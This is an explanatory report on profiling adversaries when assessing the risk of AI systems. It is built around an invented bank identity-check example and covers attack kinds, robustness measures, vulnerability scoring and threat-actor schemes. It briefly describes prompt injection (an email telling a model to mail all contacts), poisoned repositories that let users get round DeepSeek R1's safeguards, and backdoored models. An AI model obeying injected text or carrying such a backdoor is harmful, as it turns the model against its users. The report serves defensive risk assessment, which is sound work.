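# Profiling adversaries in the risk assessment of AI systems

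## Accuracy, robustness and risk when an AI system is under attack

Adversary profiling means identifying who may attack a system and describing them in enough detail to plan against them. An adversary, or threat actor, is a person, group, organisation or state that may deliberately try to make an AI system fail, steal from it or turn it to harmful use. An adversary profile describes one adversary, or one type of adversary, by characteristics such as aims, skill, access and money.

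Assessors of ordinary computer systems have profiled adversaries for years, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. AI systems have extra weaknesses because they learn their behaviour from data. An attacker can tamper with that data or craft inputs that exploit what the system learned. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and most attack terms below follow their usage.

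### The model and the system around it

A model is the part of an AI system that learned from data. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. The system also includes everything an organisation puts around the model to use it. Vassilev and colleagues count the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deployment, and the surrounding software as components of an AI system. They note that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model. A NIST draft of December 2025 defines "AI systems" more broadly, to include the applications, infrastructure and organisations that incorporate AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

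From here on, this report uses the invented example of a bank that lets people open an account from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and a model scores how alike the two faces are and how likely the selfie is to show a live person in front of the camera. The bank's software compares the scores with thresholds the bank has chosen, then opens the account, refuses it, or passes the case to an employee. Besides the model, the system includes the phone app, the thresholds, the employee, the rule on how often an applicant may try again, and the limits on what a new account can do.

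An attack can succeed against a system even when one of its models works correctly. Suppose a fraudster holds a printed photo of the document's owner up to the camera. The likeness score will be high, correctly, because both pictures show the same face. If the live-person score is also high, the bank will open an account for the impostor unless an employee looks at the selfie and notices the edge of the paper. Testing the face comparison alone would not reveal this weakness.

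### Accuracy and robustness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an international standard's definition of accuracy, the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values". For a system that sorts inputs into categories, this is the share of correct outputs. Counting each kind of error separately helps, because a bank that turns away a genuine customer has a different problem from a bank that lets in an impostor. NIST also sensibly asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but these leave out attackers unless the tester thinks to expect them. Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs when nobody is attacking.

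Robustness has two senses. In the same NIST text, it means the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use it similarly in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, for performance under disturbances and changes. Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean the ability to withstand attacks. A system can perform well under varied conditions and still withstand attacks poorly.

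Blur, poor light, a cheap camera, a ten-year-old passport photo or a kind of face that was rare in the training data will each make the bank's system somewhat less accurate. How often these natural disturbances occur does not depend on the system's weak points. By collecting a fair sample of selfies, the bank can measure how often these disturbances cause errors, and it can expect roughly the same rate next month if its customers and their phones stay much the same.

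An attacker deliberately chooses inputs that make an AI system fail. A failure too rare to noticeably affect clean accuracy may be all a fraudster needs, since the fraudster can search for it and use it repeatedly. Attackers also respond to defences, which NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) calls threat shifting. They may delay an attack, pick an easier target, commit more resources, or change their method. In AI testing, an attacker who studies a defence and changes method to defeat it is called an adaptive attacker.

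A threat model is a statement of what the tester assumes an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attack budget is the queries, attempts, time, money or skilled labour the attacker can use. Accuracy under attack is the share of correct outputs against a stated attacker with a stated budget. Worst-case robustness is accuracy under attack when the attacker finds the most damaging input the threat model allows.

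Suppose an attacker may alter each input in a fixed test set within some limit, but leaves unchanged any input the model already gets wrong. Accuracy under attack then cannot exceed clean accuracy, and worst-case robustness cannot exceed accuracy under any particular attack within the limit. A tester who tries one attack and sees accuracy hold up has therefore found only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. The true figure may be much lower, because a better attack may exist.

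A claim of robustness is unclear without a stated attacker. Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails on a language model withstands every adversarial prompt, according to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. Making a model more robust can also lower its accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training, in which developers add attack examples with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Similarly, if the bank raises its thresholds to keep impostors out, it will refuse more of its real customers.

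### Kinds of attack

Most attacks on AI systems fall into five kinds. Vassilev and colleagues classify them by the stage at which they occur, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the system is predictive (it labels or scores things) or generative (it produces content such as text or images).

- Evasion means altering the input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong output. The change may be too small for a person to notice, but it need not be: researchers have fooled road-sign recognition with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames.
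- Poisoning happens earlier. The adversary tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, before the system goes into use. In one variety, a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input carries a pattern that the adversary chose.
- Model theft, or model extraction, is the recovery of a model's design or parameters from its answers to queries. An adversary can also break into a server and copy the file, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks of that sort to conventional cybersecurity.
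- Extraction of private data also works through queries, but the adversary is after the training data. The aim may be to find out whether one person's record was in it, or to reconstruct the record.
- Prompt injection applies to systems built on language models. The adversary supplies text that the model treats as instructions, either directly as a user or indirectly, by planting the text in something the model will read. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* gives the example of an email that instructs the model to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

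People who want a generative model to produce harmful material also belong here. They have to defeat the model's safeguards, often through its prompts, which makes them attackers of the system even when they have no grievance against its owner. The 2025 taxonomy classifies this goal separately, as misuse.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals in full, which makes evasion far easier. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output, change the input in the most damaging direction, and repeat until the output is wrong. All of this can happen on the attacker's own computer, with no limit on attempts and no one monitoring them.

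With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some systems return a score, which shows whether the last change to the input helped, while others return only a final decision. In both cases, the main constraint is the number of queries the attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker could easily send that many to an open online service, but would struggle to do so against a bank that blocks applicants after a few failures. Gray-box access falls in between; for example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

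White-box and black-box attacks overlap. An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can train a substitute, work out a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the target. These attacks often work on the target too, because different models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box analysis mainly as a test against the worst case. Both labels describe access to the model but little else about the attacker. Two attackers with the same black-box access may differ greatly in skill, money and patience.

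### The bank's three attackers

The bank's first attacker is a lone opportunist who has someone else's identity document and holds a printed or on-screen photo up to the camera. The second is an organised fraud ring that uses synthetic video, meaning computer-generated footage of the document owner's face. Both have black-box access. The third is a ring that has obtained the model itself, so it has white-box access and can test its attacks privately for as long as it likes before submitting an application.

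Real identity checks face attackers much like the first two. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a US identity-verification service that several state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented images and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits that were not theirs. The count includes only the attempts that the company noticed.

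### Risk, and where the adversary enters the assessment

NIST's risk guide defines the remaining terms. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system, including floods, hardware faults and clerical mistakes as well as attacks. A threat source is whatever causes the event, so an adversary is one type of threat source. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether or not any ever does. It may lie in the model, the app or the way staff handle doubtful cases. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens and does harm within a stated period, and impact is the size of the harm. Risk combines likelihood and impact.

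Assessors first settle the purpose, scope and assumptions of the assessment. The guide's order of work after that, with the bank filled in, is:

1. Identify the threat sources. The bank has its three attackers, and also harmless ones such as an engineer who installs a faulty update.
2. Identify the threat events that those sources could cause, for example an application with a synthetic video of someone else's face.
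3. Identify the vulnerabilities that would let the event succeed, and the surrounding conditions that make harm more or less likely. A live-person score that synthetic video can satisfy is a vulnerability. The fact that no applicant ever has to visit a branch is a condition.
4. Estimate the likelihood in two parts: that the source will start the event, and that the event, once started, will do harm.
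5. Estimate the impact, such as the money lost and the trouble for a customer who finds a loan in their name.

The assessors then combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk, report it, and keep it up to date. The order is flexible, and NIST expects assessors to go back and forth between the steps.

Adversary profiling begins in the first step, where the guide requires an assessment of each hostile threat source's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically it focuses on the organisation). Assessors use these judgements in the fourth step, when they estimate likelihood. They can estimate the likelihood of an accident from historical records and other data, but for an attack they typically reason from the adversary's profile. They do not expect an attempt if the adversary knows it lacks the capability, sees no prospect of success, or has no interest in the organisation.

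On this reasoning, a lone opportunist targeting the bank will not send synthetic video while making it takes skill or money the opportunist lacks. If a cheap tool appears, that judgement is out of date, even though the bank's model has not changed. This is one reason the guide tells organisations to keep monitoring adversaries' capabilities and intent after the assessment is finished.

Testing a system's accuracy under attack helps estimate only one part of the likelihood, the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries it. Testers need the adversary profile to judge whether anyone will try and to choose which attack to imitate. NIST lists incomplete knowledge of adversaries among the main sources of uncertainty in a risk assessment, and a mistake in the profile is hard to correct later. If a bank never considers that a fraud ring might have a copy of its model, it won't test for the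 attacks such a ring could carry out, and its risk estimate will leave out the ring.

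## How adversary profiling differs from technical vulnerability analysis

Technical vulnerability analysis searches for exploitable weaknesses in a model or system, regardless of who would exploit them. At the bank, an analyst might read the app's code, compare its software libraries with public lists of known flaws, and feed the face-comparison model thousands of altered pictures to find ones it scores wrongly. The result is a list of weaknesses or the model's failure rate.

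A flaw in a bank's app exists no matter who might attack the bank or how much fraud is occurring, and a second analyst with the same tools should find it too. A profile of a fraud ring, by contrast, depends on evidence that the ring's members try not to leave behind.

### The worst-case formula

For models that label or score their inputs, researchers have a standard way to write down worst-case robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give it as:

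$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

- *x* is an ordinary input, such as a selfie, and *y* is the correct answer for it.
- *x′* is an altered version of *x*, and *f(x′)* is the model's output for that version.
- *L*, the loss, is a number for how wrong the output is. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one.
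- *D(x, x′)* is the distance between the original and the altered version, and *ε* is the limit on it. For images, a common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel.
- "max" means taking the largest loss among all the altered versions within the limit.
- *E* is the average over pairs of inputs and correct answers drawn from *𝒳*, the ordinary run of inputs. In practice, testers average over a test set.

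With the simplest loss, the formula gives the share of inputs on which an attacker can force an error, and worst-case robustness is the share on which the attacker can't. Suppose the bank's testers take 1,000 past selfies and the model misjudges 20 of them. For another 380, some change within the limit would cause an error. Clean accuracy is 98%, and worst-case robustness is 60%.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a version without a fixed limit, in which testers look for the smallest change that causes an error in each input and average the sizes of those changes. In both versions, testers usually can't determine the exact figure because they can't try every possible change. They have to search for damaging changes, and they have often missed some. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that later attacks had shown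 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their inventors reported.

### The attacker inside the formula

The formula's allowed set of changes implies an adversary who can adjust every pixel of a picture separately, by a tiny amount, and can do nothing else. An applicant to the bank, by contrast, cannot change individual pixels because the app takes the selfie itself. The applicant can instead change the lighting, wear a mask or point the camera at a screen, and each of these alters the picture far beyond any usual limit.

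The rest of the formula also contains assumptions about the attacker. Averaging means the attacker starts from an ordinary input picked at random, but a fraudster with several stolen documents would start with the one whose owner they most resemble. The simplest loss gives equal weight to refusing a genuine customer and admitting an impostor, though a fraudster gains only from the second. Taking the maximum assumes the attacker will search without limit for the strongest attack, and no term accounts for the effort or money this requires.

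Gilmer and colleagues showed how much a robustness result depends on which changes the attacker is assumed to make. They tested what was then the best defended model for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background of each picture, by any amount, and left the digit perfectly readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, which used no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. The original robustness figure may have been correct, but it did not apply to attackers who could exceed the pixel limit.

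### Two papers on why to measure robustness

Research on tiny changes to images began as a scientific puzzle. In 2013 researchers found that a change too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give a different label. A large number of papers proposing defences followed, and researchers justified many of them as security work.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on adversarial examples that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found none. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. An attacker can make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking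 the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

The paper also described an attacker who alters nothing and submits ordinary inputs until one fails. Many of the defences it reviewed increased errors on ordinary inputs, which made this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, took a different view in a separate subsection, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and carry them over to other models.

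Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which gives three reasons to evaluate robustness. The first is to defend against an adversary who will attack the system. The second is to find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. The third is to measure how far machines are from human perception, since small changes that would not mislead a person can reduce a good model to guessing.

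Only the first reason involves a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues still want a stated threat model in every case, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that has no stated limits. They accept that an attacker limited to small changes is a poor match for real ones, but defend testing against one because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. This argument is reasonable when the attacker controls the input directly, for example by uploading a file. It is weaker for the bank, where a fraudster may be unable to get a precise pixel pattern through the phone's camera.

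### The two activities side by side

| | Technical vulnerability analysis | Adversary profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What weaknesses does the system have? | Who would attack it, why, and by what means? |
| Starting point | The model, the code and the configuration | The operational environment and what an attacker could gain there |
| Information needed | Access to the system, test data, attack tools | Past incidents, fraud cases, reports on active groups, the price of attack tools |
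| Result | A list of weaknesses, or a robustness figure for a stated set of changes | Descriptions of the likely attackers |
| How it goes out of date | The system changes, or someone invents a better attack | Attackers acquire new tools, money or reasons to attack |
| Typical error | Treating every weakness as equally dangerous | Overlooking an attacker, or imagining one |

Adversary profiling and technical vulnerability analysis both involve threat models. Testers need one before they can calculate a robustness figure, and they can take it from an adversary profile or choose it for convenience. In their survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker who may have no bearing on real ones. They add that whether it suits a particular system is a separate issue that depends on the application and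 its context.

### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Security teams for ordinary software have had information about both vulnerabilities and adversaries for years, and have measured the difference. Each publicly disclosed flaw receives an identifier called a CVE. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage follows. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes these scores, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

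CVSS has optional parts for current threats and for an organisation's own circumstances, but the database leaves its users to score these. If a software maker discloses a flaw without details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10. Like the robustness formula, the published score describes what a flaw would allow, with no estimate of whether anyone will exploit it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues trained its third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), on records of attempted attacks from sensors around the world and on features of each flaw, such as its age, the maker of the affected product and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

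A repair policy can be judged by two measures. Efficiency is the share of repaired flaws that attackers went after, and coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the team repaired. If a team repairs 100 flaws and attackers use 60 of them, efficiency is 60%. If attackers use 100 flaws and the team has repaired 40 of them, coverage is 40%.

Choosing flaws to repair by EPSS rather than CVSS requires far fewer repairs for roughly the same coverage. According to *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS, a team that repaired every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would repair 50.7% of all scored flaws, with a coverage of 74.6% and an efficiency of about 6%. A team using EPSS could get roughly the same coverage by repairing 6% of flaws, at an efficiency of 47%. The company has an interest in the result, but Jacobs and colleagues had earlier reported a similar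 reduction, from 58.1% of flaws to 7.3% at a coverage of about 82%. A fifth version of EPSS followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, against 0.514 for the fourth version, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and perfection scores 1.

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

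The percentage needs careful reading, because many of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years and attackers may yet exploit some of the new ones. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide one count by the other, on the ground that the number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations may now issue identifiers. Jacobs and colleagues counted any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw between mid-2016 and the end of 2022, successful or not, and found attempts against 6.4% of all published flaws. On either count, more than nine flaws in ten have no recorded attack.

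The number of recorded flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers exploit. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Garrity found that the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 in the first half of the year, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. AI has made flaws easier to find, but so far attackers have used about the same share of these as of other flaws.

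### Three cases where the answers diverge

Suppose an analyst discovers that tiny changes to the numbers the bank's model computes from a selfie would let anyone pass as anyone else. The weakness is severe on paper, but an attacker could use it only from inside the bank's servers, and someone with that much control could simply change the decision to "accept". Mohaisen and Chen (2019), in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One*, criticise research on malware detectors for the same reason. Some attacks add noise to the features that the detector extracts from a program, which requires access to a stage of processing that the program's author never touches. Mohaisen and Chen call the assumption of such access unrealistic.

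An adversary may lack either access to a system or a motive to attack it. Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, although researchers often use tampered road signs as an example. Either judgement can change. If the bank moved the calculation onto the applicant's phone, attackers could reach the weakness in its model. An attacker may also want something other than money.

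A system can be vulnerable even when its individual models are strong. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. In one pattern, a model that should have stopped invalid inputs let them through, and later models acted on data they could not handle. Making each model more accurate did not remove the fault. They judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than carefully calculated ones, and just as hard to defend against.

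Attackers can also target the software around a model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models' files could run hidden code on the machine that loaded them. Smith and Ingram consider such attacks often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the relevant computers. VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws include 28 in AI products such as model-building tools and agent software. Attackers might also use the bank's staff. For example, a fraudster whose selfie fails might bribe the employee who reviews doubtful cases. If the bank knew from a profile that a ring recruits insiders, it would look for weaknesses among its staff.

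The same weakness can also be a minor risk with one attacker and a serious one with another. Suppose the model has a blind spot that takes around 1,000 attempts to find. The bank will block the lone opportunist long before then, but it cannot limit how many attempts a ring makes on its own copy of the model.

In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that was attacked in 2015, and the systems disagreed widely. Equipment of the kind found in substations gets very low EPSS scores, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of making money from attacking it, but a government that wants to cause a blackout does not need to make money from the attack.

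A second reason for caution, which Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge, is that their sensors mostly monitor machines that face the public internet and are poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial equipment. A power company that postponed repairs because of a low score would be planning for ordinary criminals, using records that may have missed other attackers.

### The argument for profiling

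The case for putting profiles first starts from the premise that a robustness figure holds only against a particular attacker. In the handwriting experiment, for example, the same model was either the best available or completely defenceless, depending on what the attacker could change. Hardly anyone disputes this premise, and Carlini and colleagues build it into their advice.

Attackers differ in their resources and goals. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor, the effort an attacker needs to succeed, from older research on computer security. In their trials, even attackers who knew every component of the system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so limiting failed attempts increases the work factor. The researchers recommend that threat models weigh an attacker's potential gain against the resources an attack would use.

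The third premise is that defenders cannot fix everything. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, which found that the median company repaired 15.5% of its open flaws in a month and a quarter of companies repaired less than 6.6%. Models are also difficult to fix because adversarial training usually lowers their accuracy on clean inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of when a defense is worth the accuracy it loses on clean inputs. It compares an undefended image model with one trained to resist small changes, and counts an error on an attacker's input the same as any other error. The defended model is the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time, because it gains about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses. The bank's threshold would be lower if admitting an impostor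 were worse than asking a genuine customer to try again. But to use the calculation, the bank needs an estimate of how many of its applicants are attackers, which it can't get by testing the model.

If these premises are right, and defenders can tell likely attackers from unlikely ones better than chance, they should use the attackers a system is likely to face to decide which tests to run first and which weaknesses to repair first. A profile helps to rank weaknesses, but somebody still has to find them. A defender may accept all this and still choose to prepare for the strongest attacker imaginable, a policy that *Which attacker to plan for* examines.

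### Is motive guesswork?

An obvious objection to adversary profiling is that its assumptions about motive cannot be demonstrated the way a technical weakness can. Criminals hide their intentions and change their minds. Worse, assuming that fraudsters are lazy gives a bank an excuse to leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

Technical vulnerability analysis still makes assumptions about attackers' behavior when it leaves out their motives. A tester who limits an attacker to small pixel changes is guessing what the attacker will do. A team that repairs flaws in order of severity in effect assumes that attackers are equally interested in all of them, and the CVSS figures show that this assumption performs badly.

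Much of a profile requires little guesswork about what attackers are thinking. The bank knows how many attempts it allows, how much money a new account can move on its first day, and whether outsiders can reach the machine that holds the model's files. It can look up what synthetic-video tools cost. From these facts, it can largely work out which attacks would be profitable.

Forecasts about attackers can also be tested, without a theory of their motives. Jacobs and colleagues compared the EPSS probabilities with what their sensors recorded over the following 30 days, and the two matched closely. The average squared error of the forecasts, known as the Brier score, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Small errors are easy to achieve when attackers ignore most flaws, but giving every flaw the same average chance, about 4% that month, would have scored around 0.04.

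The objection still holds where attacks are rare and aimed at particular victims, because such attackers leave few records to learn from. Even for ordinary software, the forecasts miss many exploited flaws. Hellsten and colleagues cite work by Koscinski and colleagues on flaws that the US government lists as exploited. Only 19.9% of those exploited later ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score at all before attackers used them. Records of attacks on AI systems are even more limited.

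Evidence that an attacker is active therefore deserves more trust than a belief that no attacker is interested. The bank can safely use a profile to move a weakness up its repair list, but it should move one down only for reasons it can check, such as an attacker's lack of access or an attack that costs more than the account could yield.

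## What an adversary profile contains

An adversary profile records whatever affects what an attacker can do and whether they will try. For the fraud ring targeting the bank, that includes what it hopes to steal, how many members it has, what they know about face recognition, how much they can spend, and whether any of them can access the model. Details such as the ring's nickname or home town belong in the profile only if they affect one of these.

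### Profiles and other descriptions of attackers

A threat model applies to one test or analysis. If the bank's testers assume an attacker who can submit five selfies and sees only "accepted" or "refused", they have a threat model. One profile can supply several threat models, because the same ring might send synthetic video one month and bribe an employee the next.

Older security writing uses these terms differently. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, uses "threat" to mean the attacker, so its "threat model" is close to what this report calls a profile. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* (Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart) lists four meanings of "threat": an adversary, a scenario, a method of attack, and the source of any harmful event, including a natural disaster.

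MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. The bank could look up a technique in either, but would still have to work out who might use it against a bank. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that such catalogues record past attacks, so they suit investigating incidents better than planning for people who have not yet acted. A profile complements a catalogue by narrowing it to the techniques that a particular adversary could carry out.

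A persona is an invented individual, such as "Alex, 34, a former call-centre worker with gambling debts". It can help a bank's staff picture an attacker, but invented details like Alex's age and debts look like evidence. A profile doesn't need them, and Zhang's profiles leave out identity and affiliation.

Attribution means working out who carried out a past attack. Investigators may check whether anyone has claimed responsibility or where the attacker's connections came from. A bank that never learns who sent it 40 synthetic videos can still conclude that somebody has the tools and patience to make them. Mateski and colleagues list other clues that an attack can provide, such as whether the attackers used easily acquired tools or something new, and whether they altered the logs to cover their tracks. These clues show only what the attackers chose to use. Bodeau and colleagues note that some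 organisations assume the observed methods are the best the adversary has, while others assume it has better ones it hasn't used.

### Capability, intent and targeting

Cyber Prep, the MITRE method that Bodeau and colleagues describe, helps an organisation decide how much security it needs. It rates adversaries under the same three headings as NIST's risk guide:

- Capability covers the adversary's resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity.
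- Intent covers the outcomes the adversary wants, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how strongly it feels about both.
- Targeting is how narrowly and how persistently the adversary goes after a particular organisation.

Cyber Prep grades each heading from 1 (unsophisticated) to 5 (advanced). At the bottom of the targeting scale, adversaries may have no particular victim in mind. In the middle, they use public information to pursue specific valuable organisations. At the top, they study one organisation together with its suppliers and partners.

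The intent scale is less orderly. Adversaries at levels 1 and 2 do not worry about detection. Those at levels 3 and 4 do, because they want to stay inside the victim's systems, and those at level 5 worry only if exposure would stop them from reaching their goal. Each level therefore combines ambition and caution, so a fraud ring that wants modest sums but is terrified of arrest does not fit any level well.

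The scheme's main strength is that it includes motive, so it can explain why a capable adversary leaves an organisation alone. Its weakness is the capability grade, which combines things an assessor of an AI system needs to keep separate. A criminal ring with money but no technical skill and a student with skill but no money might both be graded "moderate". The scheme also has no separate heading for time, and access to the system fits only under "opportunity".

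### The Generic Threat Matrix

Mateski and colleagues complained that many descriptions of attackers were little more than labels, such as "hacktivist", "nation state" or "script kiddie" (someone who runs other people's attack tools but can't write their own). Analysts who use such labels are more likely to assume motives and resources they haven't checked. Sandia developed the Generic Threat Matrix, which describes attackers by their attributes instead, so that different analysts would rate the same attacker alike.

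Three of the attributes describe commitment. Intensity is how far the attacker will go and what it will risk, stealth is how well it hides its activities, and time is how long it can spend preparing. The other three describe resources: the number of technical personnel, their knowledge of computers and physical systems, and access. Access is the ability to get someone inside a restricted system, whether by recruiting or blackmailing a member of staff or by breaking in.

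The matrix has eight levels, with level 1 the most dangerous. Each level specifies a value for every attribute, and the analyst picks the level that fits best. Sandia spaced the levels widely so that an attacker would rarely fall halfway between two. Mateski and colleagues consider the short list an advantage, since finding the closest match is easier than searching many combinations.

Keeping the list short requires assumptions about which attributes go together. Mateski and colleagues write that no attribute inherently depends on another, but they also give rules connecting them. Under these rules, attackers with more technical staff always have greater intensity, knowledge and access, and attackers with only one or a few technical people never have high knowledge.

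It is doubtful that these rules hold for attacks on AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text into public code repositories. The language model DeepSeek R1 later trained on these repositories, and the text let users get around its safeguards. The researcher worked alone, and the matrix has no category for a lone attacker who is highly knowledgeable.

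The matrix also records how badly an attacker wants something, but not what it wants or from whom. Mateski and colleagues treat funding as a "multiplier" rather than an attribute, partly because the value of currency changes over time. Funding can raise an attacker's knowledge or access.

### Goal, knowledge and capability in machine learning

Researchers who study attacks on models, including Vassilev and colleagues, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is a failure the attacker wants to cause, such as a wrong label, or something the attacker wants to take, such as a copy of the model. The attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box.

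In a machine-learning threat model, capability means what the attacker can control or reach, such as the input, some of the training data, or a certain number of queries. The word has a different meaning in NIST's risk guide. A government agency that can only submit selfies to the bank has high capability in the guide's sense but low capability in the machine-learning sense. Anyone who combines a security team's profile with a machine-learning team's threat model should check which sense each team means.

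This scheme describes an attacker's access to the model better than the others do, but it covers little else. It would therefore describe the bank's lone opportunist and its fraud ring in nearly the same way.

### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

In a report on how AI companies could protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) in consultation with security experts. Each level describes attacks comparable to the work of a team of a certain size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of AI companies' techniques and know-how.

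| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack equipment, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
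| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

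The OC levels rate operations, so one organisation can appear at several levels. Experienced hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately count as OC1, and a capable group doing low-priority work counts as OC2. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. To use the scale, an assessor has to judge how much effort an adversary would put into a particular target. That depends on the adversary's motive, which the scale does not cover.

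RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies. It combines funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and each level includes all the abilities of the levels below. This suits RAND's purpose of working out defences for each level that build on those for the level before, but it suits a small, well-funded group or a large, poorly funded one much less well.

A budget can also be misleading. RAND gives the example of an attack that someone might price at $500,000 because it needs a previously unknown browser flaw. A state that already has such a flaw can reuse it for much less.

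The attacker's level hardly matters for some attacks. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes.

### Zhang's six attributes

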